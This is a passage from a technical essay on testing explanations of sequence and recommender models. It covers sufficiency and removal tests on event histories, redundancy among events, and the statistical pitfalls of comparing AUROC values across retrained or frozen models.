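They then compared how well the chosen events and the leftover events predicted the future, by subtracting the log perplexity given the chosen events from the log perplexity given the leftovers. Lower perplexity means a better prediction, so a positive difference means that the chosen events predict better. On badge records from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, with 50 past and 15 future events, the learned selector averaged 0.53. A greedy search, which repeatedly took out the event whose removal hurt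 the prediction most, averaged −0.15. Random selection averaged −0.73, presumably because the chosen sets were much smaller than the leftovers.

The greedy search's negative average shows the weakness of a removal condition. The search picked events by how much their removal damaged the prediction, yet on average those events predicted the future slightly worse than the events it left out. Even the learned selector failed on some histories, although its average doesn't show this. Its standard deviation across histories was 0.71, so if the values were normally distributed, the events it left out would have predicted better in nearly a quarter of cases.

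### Two conditions at once

The successor, *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), adds a keep-only condition. Its method, CFF, seeks the smallest set of past events that meets both. Let p be the geometric mean of the densities that the model gives to the actual future events, which is the inverse of perplexity. The conditions are

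p(kept events) / p(full history) ≥ 0.9

p(remaining events) / p(full history) ≤ 0.5

These are the default thresholds, except that the second is 0.6 for reviews on Yelp.

A set of events can satisfy either condition alone and still predict worse than the events left out, which the researchers call an irrational explanation. Suppose p is 0.40 for a full history. Removing a new-device login might lower it to 0.18, or 45% of the full value, which satisfies the removal condition. But the login alone might give only 0.05, much less than the 0.18 from the rest of the history. With the keep-only condition alone, one of several similar page visits might give 0.37 and pass, while the remaining events, including the other visits, give 0.39. In the experiments, using either condition alone produced irrational explanations across the thresholds the researchers tried.

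Requiring both conditions excludes these cases, but the resulting set is not necessarily the smallest that can reproduce a prediction, because CFF has to include nearly every copy of the evidence. In the A-B-C example, where A and B are interchangeable, A and C are enough to reproduce the full score. They fail CFF's removal condition because removing them leaves B, which still gives 75% of that score. A and B fail the keep-only condition because they also give only 75%. The smallest set that passes both conditions is the whole history.

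#### How CFF searches

CFF trains a transformer to give each past event a probability of selection. It samples selections from these probabilities and has the frozen model score both the selected and the remaining events. The loss penalises violations of sufficiency or necessity and increases with the share of events selected. Because a yes-or-no selection has no useful gradient, CFF uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which makes hard selections on the forward pass and uses the gradient of a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

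To explain a new history, CFF sorts the events by selection probability and adds them one at a time until both conditions hold. The paper describes this as taking constant time, although it has to run the predictive model after each addition. CFF was still 6 to 10 times faster than the two baselines. One is a greedy search that at each step moves the event that most widens the gap between the kept and remaining events. The other adds events at random.

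| Dataset | Past events | Future events | CFF | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 50 | 15 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.7 |
| Retweet | 35 | 10 | 14.4 | 18.1 | 33.2 |
| Retweet | 35 | 20 | 28.1 | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| Yelp | 35 | 10 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 31.6 |
| Yelp | 35 | 20 | 18.2 | 22.6 | 34.1 |

The last three columns give the average number of events each method needed. CFF always needed the fewest, but its sets still contained 29% to 80% of the history in the cases shown. Predicting further ahead takes more events, and so do stricter thresholds. On Stack Overflow, raising the keep-only threshold from 0.51 to 0.99 while holding the removal threshold at 0.5 increased the average set from 14.8 to 34.3 events.

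On Retweet with 10 future events, the random baseline had to move about 33 of the 35 past events into the kept set. A set that large almost certainly meets the keep-only condition, so the removal condition must have been the obstacle. This means that two or three leftover events chosen at random were typically enough to give more than half of the full-history value of p. Either many past events carry the same information, or the model needs little history for this task. The second explanation is plausible because the model predicts each future event with the earlier ones as input.

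This also undermines the paper's proof that a qualifying set always exists. The proof assumes that perplexity becomes infinite when no past events remain, but a real model can still make a prediction with finite perplexity from base rates and the earlier future events. If that prediction exceeds half of the full-history p, no selection, not even the complete history, can meet the removal condition.

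#### What the selected events predict

The researchers also had the model generate the next events from CFF's selection and measured their distance from the real ones, based on how much moving, inserting and deleting of events it takes to turn one sequence into the other. For Stack Overflow with 50 past events, the distance was 1.452 from CFF's selection, 1.522 from equally many random events and 1.408 from the full history. CFF's selection therefore closed about 61% of the gap between random events and the full history. But even with a random half of the history, the predictions were only 8% further from the real events than with all of it, which suggests that much of the evidence is diffuse or redundant.

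On Yelp with 25 past and 10 future events, CFF's selection did slightly better than the full history, at 1.736 against 1.743. Liu and colleagues suggest that the selection removes noise. However, CFF's selector also takes the real future events as input, so it may have selected past events that happen to predict them. Because it needs those future events, its selection explains how the history accounts for what happened, which may differ from what the model predicted, and a bank could not run it when making a prediction.

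### Changing a recommendation

For recommenders, a necessity search usually looks for the smallest set of past interactions whose removal changes the recommendation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) gives the example of a user whose top recommendation is *The Godfather II*. If the user had not watched *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*, the system would have recommended *Apt Pupil* instead.

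Their method, ACCENT, estimates how the scores would change if the recommender were trained without a particular interaction. It does this with influence functions, which use gradients and second derivatives to approximate the effect of dropping a training example. For each possible replacement, ACCENT sorts the user's interactions by how much they contribute to the recommended item's lead over it. It then adds interactions to the removal set until

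Σ influence on the lead > score of the recommended item − score of the replacement

and returns the smallest set found across all the replacements. If *The Godfather II* leads by 0.30 and two films account for 0.18 and 0.14 of that lead, removing both should be enough.

To check the sets, Tran and colleagues retrained two recommenders without the interactions in them for each of 452 MovieLens users. The predicted replacement ranked first in 57% of cases for one recommender, with an average of 4.7 removals, and in 82% for the other, with 2.8. Ranking interactions by their effect on the recommended item's lead over the replacement, instead of on the item's own score, made the sets much smaller. For the first recommender, ranking by the item's own score took an average of 9.1 removals and succeeded slightly less often.

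Redundancy is a problem for this kind of search because ACCENT adds up estimates made for one interaction at a time. As with leave-one-out, two interchangeable films both get an influence of zero. ACCENT stops when the next interaction has no positive influence, so it would never test removing both films together.

The size of a removal set also depends on how far the top recommendation's score is ahead of the alternatives. When the lead is small, removing one interaction can change the recommendation, even if that interaction contributed little to its score. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that ACCENT did worse when the recommender was more accurate, and suggests that weak models make less confident recommendations that are easier to overturn. In its tests on 100 users per dataset, ACCENT's sets of about 10 to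 13 removals worked after retraining for 54% of MovieLens users but only 27% to 29% of Yelp users.

#### Measuring the effect by retraining

A yes-or-no result does not show how close a failed removal came to changing the recommendation. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, retrain the model without the explanation's items and then compute

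(highest score of any other item) − (score of the originally recommended item)

A positive value means that another item has taken first place, and a larger value means a more decisive change. A version that takes less computation keeps the item vectors fixed and refits only the user vectors.

They compared these scores with ratings from 384 people, who judged three-film explanations for recommendations based on nine-film histories. Correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 for full retraining and from 0.33 to 0.42 for the cheaper version. The survey had only twelve questions, and if each correlation was calculated from twelve averages, even 0.46 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Genre overlap did better than either version on ratings of whether an explanation helped people understand the system. Such ratings show what people find convincing, but people cannot tell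 from a list of films which ones the model relied on.

Shortcuts that avoid full retraining do not always remove the influence of deleted interactions. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues continued training an existing model without the deleted interaction, their explanations succeeded for at most 10% of users. They attribute this to the model having already learned from the interaction. Yao and colleagues instead refit a user's vector from the remaining items, which removes the deleted interaction's direct effect on that user.

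#### How many removals it takes

More recent comparisons keep the recommender frozen and delete interactions from its input. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested eleven methods on six recommenders. With a matrix factorization model on MovieLens-1M, ACCENT pushed a chosen film out of the top three in 18% of cases, removing one film on average. LXR, the neural explainer that Varasteh and colleagues had re-examined, succeeded in 81% of cases but removed an average of 11.2 films. On a sparse set of Amazon fashion purchases, LXR succeeded in 74% of cases with an average of 1.8 removals. But users in that dataset had about 5.5 interactions on average, so LXR removed a third of a typical history, compared with 12% on MovieLens.

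A method's sets can therefore look small because its search stops early. Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, allowed up to 50 removals to push the top film out of the top five on MovieLens-1M. ACCENT then succeeded for 99% of users, removing 10.4 films on average. The recommender was also different, but the higher limit probably explains much of the improvement. Across seven methods, the average ranged from 10.4 to 20.8 removals, and at most 7% of the successful sets contained fewer than three films. The averages leave out those smallest sets, so they are slightly too high.

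In Barkan and colleagues' keep-only test of SPINRec on an autoencoder, two films were more than enough to reach the full-profile score. Cahlik and colleagues used the same method on the same type of recommender, but had to remove an average of 12.3 films to displace the top recommendation. The two studies trained separate models, and one measured scores while the other measured ranks. Still, redundancy would produce this pattern. If a dozen films support the same recommendation, two can be enough to produce it, and removing two leaves ten others in place.

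### Small differences in a removal test

When removal changes performance only slightly, the four outcomes become hard to tell apart. Nigam, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LUMOS*, describe a model that predicts user behaviour on the Indian fantasy-sports platform Dream11. Besides each user's activity over 360 days, the model receives the sports calendar for those days and for the week ahead. The calendar is context shared by all users, separate from their own events. The researchers removed its past and future parts and measured how well the model predicted which users would leave:

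| Calendar information | Loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future | 0.3331 | 0.9300 |
| Past only | 0.3350 | 0.9294 |
| Future only | 0.3349 | 0.9297 |
| None | 0.3345 | 0.9298 |

Removing either part of the calendar alone raised the loss more than removing both. Nigam and colleagues conclude that the two parts are complementary, because the model needs to connect a user's response to past matches with similar upcoming matches. But if the parts were useful only together, removing one should raise the loss as much as removing both, not more. This holds at least after retraining, because a new model could learn to ignore the remaining part. With a frozen model, keeping only one part might disrupt the predictions more than removing both.

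Chance is a simpler explanation. The AUROC differences from the complete model are at most 0.0006, and the LUMOS paper reports no repeated runs. The standard deviation between runs of Meituan's click model was below 0.0005. Elsewhere, the LUMOS paper gives a loss of 0.3347 for what appears to be the same complete model, which would be slightly worse than the 0.3345 for the model without the calendar. But the ablation covers only one of the model's tasks, so the two losses may not measure the same thing.

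Based on the figures, the calendar appears to add little to this prediction, but the reason is unclear. The calendar may be redundant because a user's own activity already reveals when the important matches took place, or it may be irrelevant to whether users leave. Training several models on the calendar without user activity would help distinguish these explanations.

### Looking for a second sufficient set

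The most direct test for redundancy is to remove a sufficient set and look for another in what remains. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines such a set, which it calls a sufficient input subset, as a minimal set of inputs that leads to the same decision when all the others are missing. It finds these sets by backward selection, which for events means repeatedly removing the event whose loss lowers the score least.

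An analyst can repeat the search to collect several sets that share no events. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) gives the conditions for such a collection S₁, …, S_N, with τ as the score needed for the decision:

- f(Sₙ) ≥ τ for every set;
- no smaller part of any Sₙ reaches τ;
- f(R) < τ for the events R that belong to none of the sets.

In the A-B-C example with τ = 0.6, the first set could be A alone. After its removal, B alone also reaches 0.6, so B is a second set. Only C is left, and it scores 0.2, so the search ends. With τ = 0.8, the first set has to contain the banner click, C, and either of the two interchangeable comparison-page visits, A or B. The remaining visit reaches only 0.6, and no other event can replace C, so there is no second set.

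The analyst has to rank the events again after each removal. If events A and B are redundant, leave-one-out gives B no influence while A is present, so B could be near the bottom of the original ranking, and a test of the next-highest events would miss it. Backward selection that removes one event at a time takes up to 5,050 model runs for 100 events and 500,500 for 1,000, so the analyst may have to remove events in groups when the history is long.

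The number of sets found is a lower limit on the redundancy, because it depends on which set the search finds first. Suppose the minimal sufficient sets are events 1 and 2, events 1 and 3, and events 2 and 4. An analyst who starts with events 1 and 2 finds no second set, since events 3 and 4 are not sufficient together. An analyst who starts with events 1 and 3 also finds events 2 and 4. Repeating the search from different starting sets reduces the risk of missing redundancy.

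The no-events and random baselines from keep-only tests also help prevent false positives here. An empty history should score below τ, and so should most random sets of the same size. If random sets usually reach τ, the evidence is spread so widely that finding a second set is not very informative about the first.

A search for a second sufficient set can give different results for a frozen model and a retrained one. The frozen model can already use any second set that works with it, whereas retraining may find a substitute that only the new model has learned to use. To test Capital One's result with retraining, one would remove the two top-ranked visits from every customer's history, rank the remaining visits again with the full-history model, and train a new model on the top two. With the same static context for all models, an AUROC close to that of the original two-visit model, and well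 above that of a model with no visits, would show that the first two visits were sufficient but replaceable.

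## What a change in AUROC measures

Capital One reported its two-visit result as a difference between two AUROCs. This is the difference in the share of applicant and non-applicant pairs that each model ranks correctly. It doesn't show which pairs changed order or how far any score moved.

### Equal AUROCs, different customers

Suppose three of six customers apply for a card. The table gives the six customers' scores from a full-history model, from a model that receives only a few events, and from the full-history model with every score divided by ten.

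| Customer | Applied? | Full history | Few events | Full history, divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Ben | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Cleo | Yes | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Dan | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Eva | No | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Finn | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| AUROC | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Log loss | | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.44 |

In all three columns, eight of the nine pairs are in the correct order. But the full-history model wrongly puts Dan above Cleo, while the model with few events wrongly puts Eva above Ana. If the bank sends offers to the three customers with the highest scores, only Ben gets an offer under both models.

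The scores in the last column add up to 0.27 expected applications, although three customers applied. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states the general rule that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the frequency of the outcome.

Log loss detects the shrunken scores but not the disagreement about Ana and Cleo, because the two models give the applicants as a group the same set of scores. Detecting that disagreement requires comparing scores customer by customer, as the score differences used with frozen scoring do.

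AUROC also gives a pair at the bottom of the list the same weight as a pair at the top. Suppose 400 of 100,000 customers apply, and all 400 rank just below 2,000 customers who don't. The AUROC is 0.98, but a campaign aimed at the top 2,000 reaches no applicants.

Individual predictions can vary widely between training runs even when the AUROC barely changes. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained the same recurrent network 200 times on intensive-care records, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices in training. The AUROC for predicting death averaged 0.862, with a standard deviation of 0.003. For some patients, the predicted risk differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points between runs.

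The spread can be wider when the modelling choices differ too. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk with different methods, measurements, hospitals and training samples. The mean AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93. With 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient still spanned 0.39 on average, and 0.99 in the worst case. When only the training sample varied, the average span was 0.04.

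A model retrained on a few events will disagree with the original about some customers even if the missing events were irrelevant, because retraining alone changes some predictions. Before attributing the disagreement to the missing events, the analyst should retrain the full-history model with a new seed and measure how much those two models disagree. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) proposes two measures of this instability: the width of the central 95% of a person's predictions over repeated training, and the share of pairs of runs that lead to different decisions about that person.

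In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 training examples, changing the seed of a two-layer network gave a width of 0.137 for people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, while redrawing the training data gave 0.491. On these figures, the seed's effect is a little more than a quarter as large, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable.

### Percentages of AUROC

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a percentage of the whole AUROC understates how much discrimination a model has lost. A better measure is the share of the discrimination above chance:

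(AUROC of full history − AUROC of kept events) / (AUROC of full history − 0.5)

The same relative fall in AUROC removes a larger share of the discrimination above chance (0.50) when the starting value is lower. A 4% fall from 0.90 is 0.036, or 9% of the 0.40 above chance, while a 4% fall from 0.70 is 0.028, or 14% of the 0.20 above chance. Capital One has not published its starting value, but a 2% fall would remove 4.5% of the discrimination above chance if that value were 0.90 and 12% if it were 0.60.

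Relative percentages can make a loss look like a gain. Nigam and colleagues compared user embeddings from their multi-task model with embeddings from single-task models, and report a 4.0% improvement on one task, where AUROC rose from 0.425 to 0.442. Both values are worse than chance, and reversing the scores would give 0.575 and 0.558, so the embedding with the higher reported AUROC separates the two groups less well. On another task, AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.722, which is reported as a 7.4% improvement, although the margin above chance rose by 29%.

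On similar data, a model with much cruder information can also come within about 2% of the best AUROC. *EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko et al., 2024) compared nine models on event sequences, including a dataset of bank clients' transactions with four kinds of purchase to predict. On that dataset, the best model, a recurrent network, had a mean AUROC of 0.827. A simple network that received only an aggregate of each client's events, with no information about their order, reached 0.809, which is 2.2% lower. A similar AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence that two models work in similar ways.

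### Keeping and removing the same event

A keep-only test and a removal test can give very different losses in AUROC for the same events. A model with normally distributed scores illustrates how large the difference can be.

Suppose the scores of applicants and non-applicants both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are d′ apart. The difference between a random applicant's score and a random non-applicant's then has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

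AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, give the version for several measurements, which here are events:

AUROC = Φ(√(D/2)), with D = δᵀV⁻¹δ

The vector δ holds the difference in means for each event, and V is the covariance matrix within each group. If the events are independent, D is the sum of their squared d′ values.

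If the full history has a d′ of 1.8 and the top event alone has a d′ of 1.5, their AUROCs are 0.898 and 0.856, so keeping only the top event lowers AUROC by 4.8%. If the other events are independent of the top event, their combined d′ is √(1.8² − 1.5²) = 0.995, so removing the top event lowers AUROC to 0.759, a fall of 15.5%.

Suppose the other events include an exact copy of the top event, in addition to the same independent evidence as before. Keeping only the top event gives the same AUROC as before, but removing it no longer lowers AUROC.

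Removing the top event can also lower AUROC by more than 15.5%. Suppose the top event is a large purchase, and the other events show only how much the customer usually spends. Usual spending is the same on average for applicants and non-applicants, so it predicts nothing alone, but it gives the model a baseline for whether the purchase is unusual. If usual spending and the size of the purchase have a correlation of 0.55 within each group, the full history again has a d′ of about 1.8. Without the purchase, AUROC falls to 0.5, the level of chance.

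| What the other events contain | Full history | Top event only | Without the top event | Keep-only loss | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 0.898 | 0.856 | 0.759 | 4.8% | 15.5% |
| A copy of the top event and independent evidence | 0.898 | 0.856 | 0.898 | 4.8% | 0% |
| Only context for the top event | 0.898 | 0.856 | 0.500 | 4.8% | 44.3% |

The same keep-only loss is thus compatible with no removal loss and with the loss of all discrimination.

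### Why AUROC flattens near the top

In the independent case, the top event supplies 69% of the squared d′ but reaches 95% of the full AUROC on its own. The other events supply the remaining 31% and together reach 85%. Both parts look nearly sufficient because AUROC rises more slowly as evidence accumulates. The next table shows the effect of adding an independent event with a d′ of 1 to histories that already contain different amounts of evidence.

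| d′ before | AUROC before | AUROC after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.760 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.841 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.004 |

The event is equally informative in every row. In the last row, dropping it would lower AUROC by only 0.4%, so an analyst could easily mistake it for an irrelevant event.

A simulation in the biomarker paper has the same pattern. Fifteen measurements together give an AUROC of 0.841. A sixteenth, with a d′ of 0.6, would reach 0.664 by itself but raises the combined AUROC only to 0.861.

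*Position* (2026), a paper on models for heart recordings, found this flattening in practice. For one heart condition, every method had an AUROC close to the maximum, even a network with random weights in which only the final classifier had been trained. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the highest-scored patients have the condition, separated the methods much better.

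### Uncertainty from the test customers

The measured difference between two models' AUROCs depends partly on which customers happen to be in the test set. If both models score the same customers, the analyst should use a paired comparison, because a customer who is hard to rank tends to lower both AUROCs.

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published the standard method in 1988. For each applicant, the analyst computes the share of non-applicants with lower scores under each model and takes the difference between the two shares. For each non-applicant, the analyst does the same with the share of applicants who have higher scores. The standard error of the AUROC difference is then

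SE = √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

where s₊² and s₋² are the variances of these differences among the n₊ applicants and n₋ non-applicants. Dividing the AUROC difference by SE gives a z-score, and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

A bootstrap estimates the standard error of the difference in AUROC with less algebra. The package *pROC* resamples the test cases with replacement, 2,000 times by default, and computes both AUROCs on each sample. The standard deviation of the differences between the two AUROCs is the estimated standard error.

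*EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026), which describes a model of bank histories trained on a public dataset, provides realistic standard errors. The standard error was about 0.006 for one model's mean AUROC over four products, and about 0.005 for the difference between two models tested on the same customers. If the models had been tested on separate groups of the same size, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.0085.

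When an outcome is rare, the standard error of AUROC depends mostly on the number of positive cases. In Burakov's tests of how well the model predicts particular kinds of transaction, the standard error was 0.019 for a kind with 59 positives and 0.006 for one with 770. Each client also appeared in the data once a month for twelve months, so the rows are not independent. In a simulation of such data, treating the rows as independent gave a standard error of 0.0102, while a bootstrap over whole clients gave 0.0132. The KuaiRand histories overlap heavily, so a bootstrap on them should also resample whole users.

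### Uncertainty from training

DeLong's method treats both models as fixed, so it suits frozen scoring. Chen and colleagues stress that it does not cover retraining, because a new training run would produce a different model with a different AUROC.

This variation is much larger on some datasets than on others. Osin and colleagues trained each model 20 times, changing the seed and the training-validation split. On the bank transactions, the best model's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.001. On shopping data from Taobao, the standard deviation was 0.013 for a transformer and 0.023 for Mamba. A 2% loss from Mamba's mean AUROC of 0.693 is 0.014, and two Mamba runs would typically differ by more than that.

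Burakov found that even the ranking of two designs can depend on the seed. The difference in mean AUROC between a hierarchical model and a plain transformer was 0.003, smaller than the 0.018 difference between two seeds of the plain transformer. *Individual predictions matter* (2019), a study of X-ray classifiers, however, found that variation across training runs did not grossly exceed what common statistical tests estimate. But all its networks started from the same pretrained weights, which may have limited the variation.

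Measuring how much AUROC varies across training seeds doesn't show how much it varies across data draws, or vice versa. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained small classifiers on eight draws of data, with eight seeds for each. The median standard deviation of AUROC was 0.0071 across draws and 0.0081 across seeds. Treating all 64 runs as independent draws would have made the confidence intervals for the effect of the data too narrow by a median factor of 2.1.

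For a retrained keep-only test with r runs of each model, a rough total is

SE_total = √(SE_paired² + (s_full² + s_kept²)/r)

where s_full and s_kept are the standard deviations across seeds. Take a paired standard error of 0.005 and a seed standard deviation of 0.008 for both models. With one run each, the total is 0.012, and a 95% interval extends about 0.024 either side of the measured difference. A 2% loss from 0.90 is only 0.018, so this experiment could not distinguish it from zero. With five runs each, the interval shrinks to about 0.014 either side, and the same loss would stand out.

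Frozen scoring describes one trained model, so a claim about a type of model still requires several training runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) altered the time of day and the mix of laboratory tests in hospital records, then ran two networks that differed only in their random seed. The alterations changed both networks' decisions, but mostly for different patients. A removal test could similarly affect predictions for different customers in two bank models that differ only in their seed.

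Another bias arises when the baseline is the best of several models. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that the highest of several noisy AUROCs is, on average, too high. If ten equally good models had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.005, the highest AUROC would overstate the true value by about 0.008. A keep-only loss measured against that model would look larger than it is. Choosing the best model on one set of customers and measuring the loss on another avoids the problem.

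### Claims that two results are nearly the same

A statistical test that finds no significant difference does not establish that a few events are sufficient, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), which compares ways of predicting deaths among cancer patients, uses a stricter criterion, counting two methods as equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for their difference lies within ±0.03 AUROC.

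Suppose a keep-only test finds an AUROC loss of 0.010. If the interval runs from −0.020 to 0.040, the result is inconclusive, because the interval includes both zero and a substantial loss. If it runs from 0.006 to 0.014, it excludes zero but stays within the equivalence margin, so the results differ by little enough to count as equivalent.

The margin should depend on the starting AUROC. A margin of 0.03 is generous when the AUROC is close to 1. For example, if a history has an AUROC of 0.943, the drop from losing an event with a d′ of 1 would still fall within that margin. The analyst should choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any loss can look small afterwards.

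### Measures to report beside AUROC

Log loss can reveal changes that AUROC misses. In the last row of the table on adding events, dropping the event lowers AUROC by 0.4%, but it raises log loss by 16%, from about 0.143 to 0.166, assuming equal numbers of applicants and non-applicants and perfectly calibrated probabilities. A keep-only test that reports both metrics would show that the event still made the predictions considerably more certain.

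If log loss rises and AUROC stays the same, a calibration plot can help explain why. It compares the average prediction with the share who applied in each group of customers with similar predictions. If most of the kept events support an application, a frozen model may predict 8% for customers of whom only 4% apply. The analyst can then use a separate set of customers to fit a correction that preserves the order of the scores. If the corrected log loss is close to the full-history value, the kept events retained most of the predictive information and only the scale was wrong, although the uncorrected probabilities still don't reproduce the original ones.

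*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends AUROC and calibration plots. It treats log loss as acceptable but not essential, because it favors assessing discrimination and calibration separately. Log loss matters more in a keep-only test, because a calibration plot alone can look perfect for a model that has lost a lot of information. For example, a model that gives every customer the average application rate is well calibrated but can't help choose between them.

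Calibration also varies between training runs. In the 200 runs by Dusenberry and colleagues, the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed rates) was 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.004, a quarter of that value. Retraining a single model therefore gives a poor estimate of how much shortening the history worsens calibration.

Results by subgroup can reveal a loss confined to a small share of customers. If AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.72 within one tenth of the customers and stayed at 0.90 within the rest, the weighted average would fall by only 2%. In a keep-only test, the most useful grouping is by length of history. Customers with only two visits lose nothing in a two-visit test, because the model still receives their full history. Many such customers can hide a serious loss among those with long histories. Grouping by the age of the top-ranked events would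 show whether the test works only for customers whose important events are recent.

Subgroup results also need repeated runs. Across the random seeds in Dusenberry and colleagues' study, models that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44 between the two groups' areas under the precision–recall curve. A drop in performance for one group in a single retrained model may therefore come from the seed rather than the missing events.

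An overall AUROC also includes pairs of customers from different subgroups, and these can dominate a comparison. Burakov's dataset has no transactions after December 2022, so 99.1% of the January 2023 rows counted as customers who had stopped transacting. A model could rank those rows correctly just by recognising the month. Two ways of training the same design had AUROCs of 0.910 and 0.830 with January included, but both reached 0.93 without it.

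## From influential events to the model's reasoning

Suppose a bank ranks the events in its customers' histories by influence, finds that two stand out in each history, and runs both a keep-only test and a removal test. The results suggest an argument:

1. These events have the highest influence scores.
2. From these events alone, the model gives nearly the full-history result.
3. Without them, the model discriminates less well.
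4. Therefore, the model reasons from these events.

A model relies on an event if its output for that customer would change without the event. The conclusion that a model reasons from Ana's visits to the comparison page is stronger, because it includes a claim about what the model computes from those visits, for instance that it treats them as signs of interest in a card.

Katariya and colleagues have evidence for the first premise at Capital One, and for a version of the second in which a newly trained model replaces the original. They did not test the third, and the conclusion would not follow even if all three were true.

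### The highest scores

The first premise depends on the attribution method as well as the model. The A-B-C model, where A and B are interchangeable, has a full score of 0.8 and Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. An additive model that assigns 0.3 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C has the same full score and Shapley values. Removing A lowers the additive model's score by 0.3 but leaves the A-B-C model's score unchanged, so an analyst can't tell from the Shapley values what removing an event would do.

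Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average baseline output. If a model adds up a separate function of each input, a linear method scores each input by its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

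The theorem concerns questions about how the output responds when one input changes within a chosen range around its current value. For example, would a slightly larger payment raise or lower Ana's score? Suppose the analyst has to answer from the attribution scores alone. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models where the score rises, and sensitivity the lowest over all models where it falls. Then

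specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline gives some weight to values outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods explain linear models correctly.

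A simple case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the score is a sum of separate contributions from each event, and one event is a payment with a scaled value of 1 and a baseline of 0. In one model, the payment's contribution rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 as the payment goes from 0 to 1. In another, it rises to 0.6 at a payment of 0.5, then falls to 0.4 at a payment of 1. A complete and linear method attributes 0.4 to the payment in both models, but a slightly smaller payment would lower the first model's score and raise the second's.

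The theorem is about the worst case, so attribution could still work well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

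For user histories, the theorem applies most directly to continuous fields such as amounts and time gaps. It doesn't cover the choice between keeping and removing an event, although the two models with equal Shapley values show that a similar problem can arise there. It also doesn't cover attention weights or Grad-SAM, the scores Capital One used, because neither is complete, but this isn't evidence that they do better.

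*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Unlike earlier, "complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs. The proof starts from the fact that many equally good models can rely on different inputs. If one training run produces a model that relies mainly on visit 3 and another produces one that relies mainly on visit 4, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them.

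The best defence of the first premise is that the ranking only has to suggest candidate events. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question about a model by running it repeatedly on altered inputs, as keep-only and removal tests do. If these tests succeed, it hardly matters that the ranking had no guarantee of its own.

### Results from the top events alone

If the bank tests the second premise on the frozen model, a good result shows that the events are sufficient for the output. The model may still have used other events with the full history, because redundant events can produce the same output. A person may also find the sufficient inputs meaningless.

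Both problems appear in Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They took photographs from CIFAR-10 and used backward selection to find the 5% of pixels, about 51 out of 1,024, that best preserved a network's confidence in its own prediction. They set the other pixels to zero. These are the accuracies for one network design:

| Pixels shown | Network trained on full photographs | New network trained on the same kind of input |
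|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | Not applicable |
| Selected 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Random 5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |

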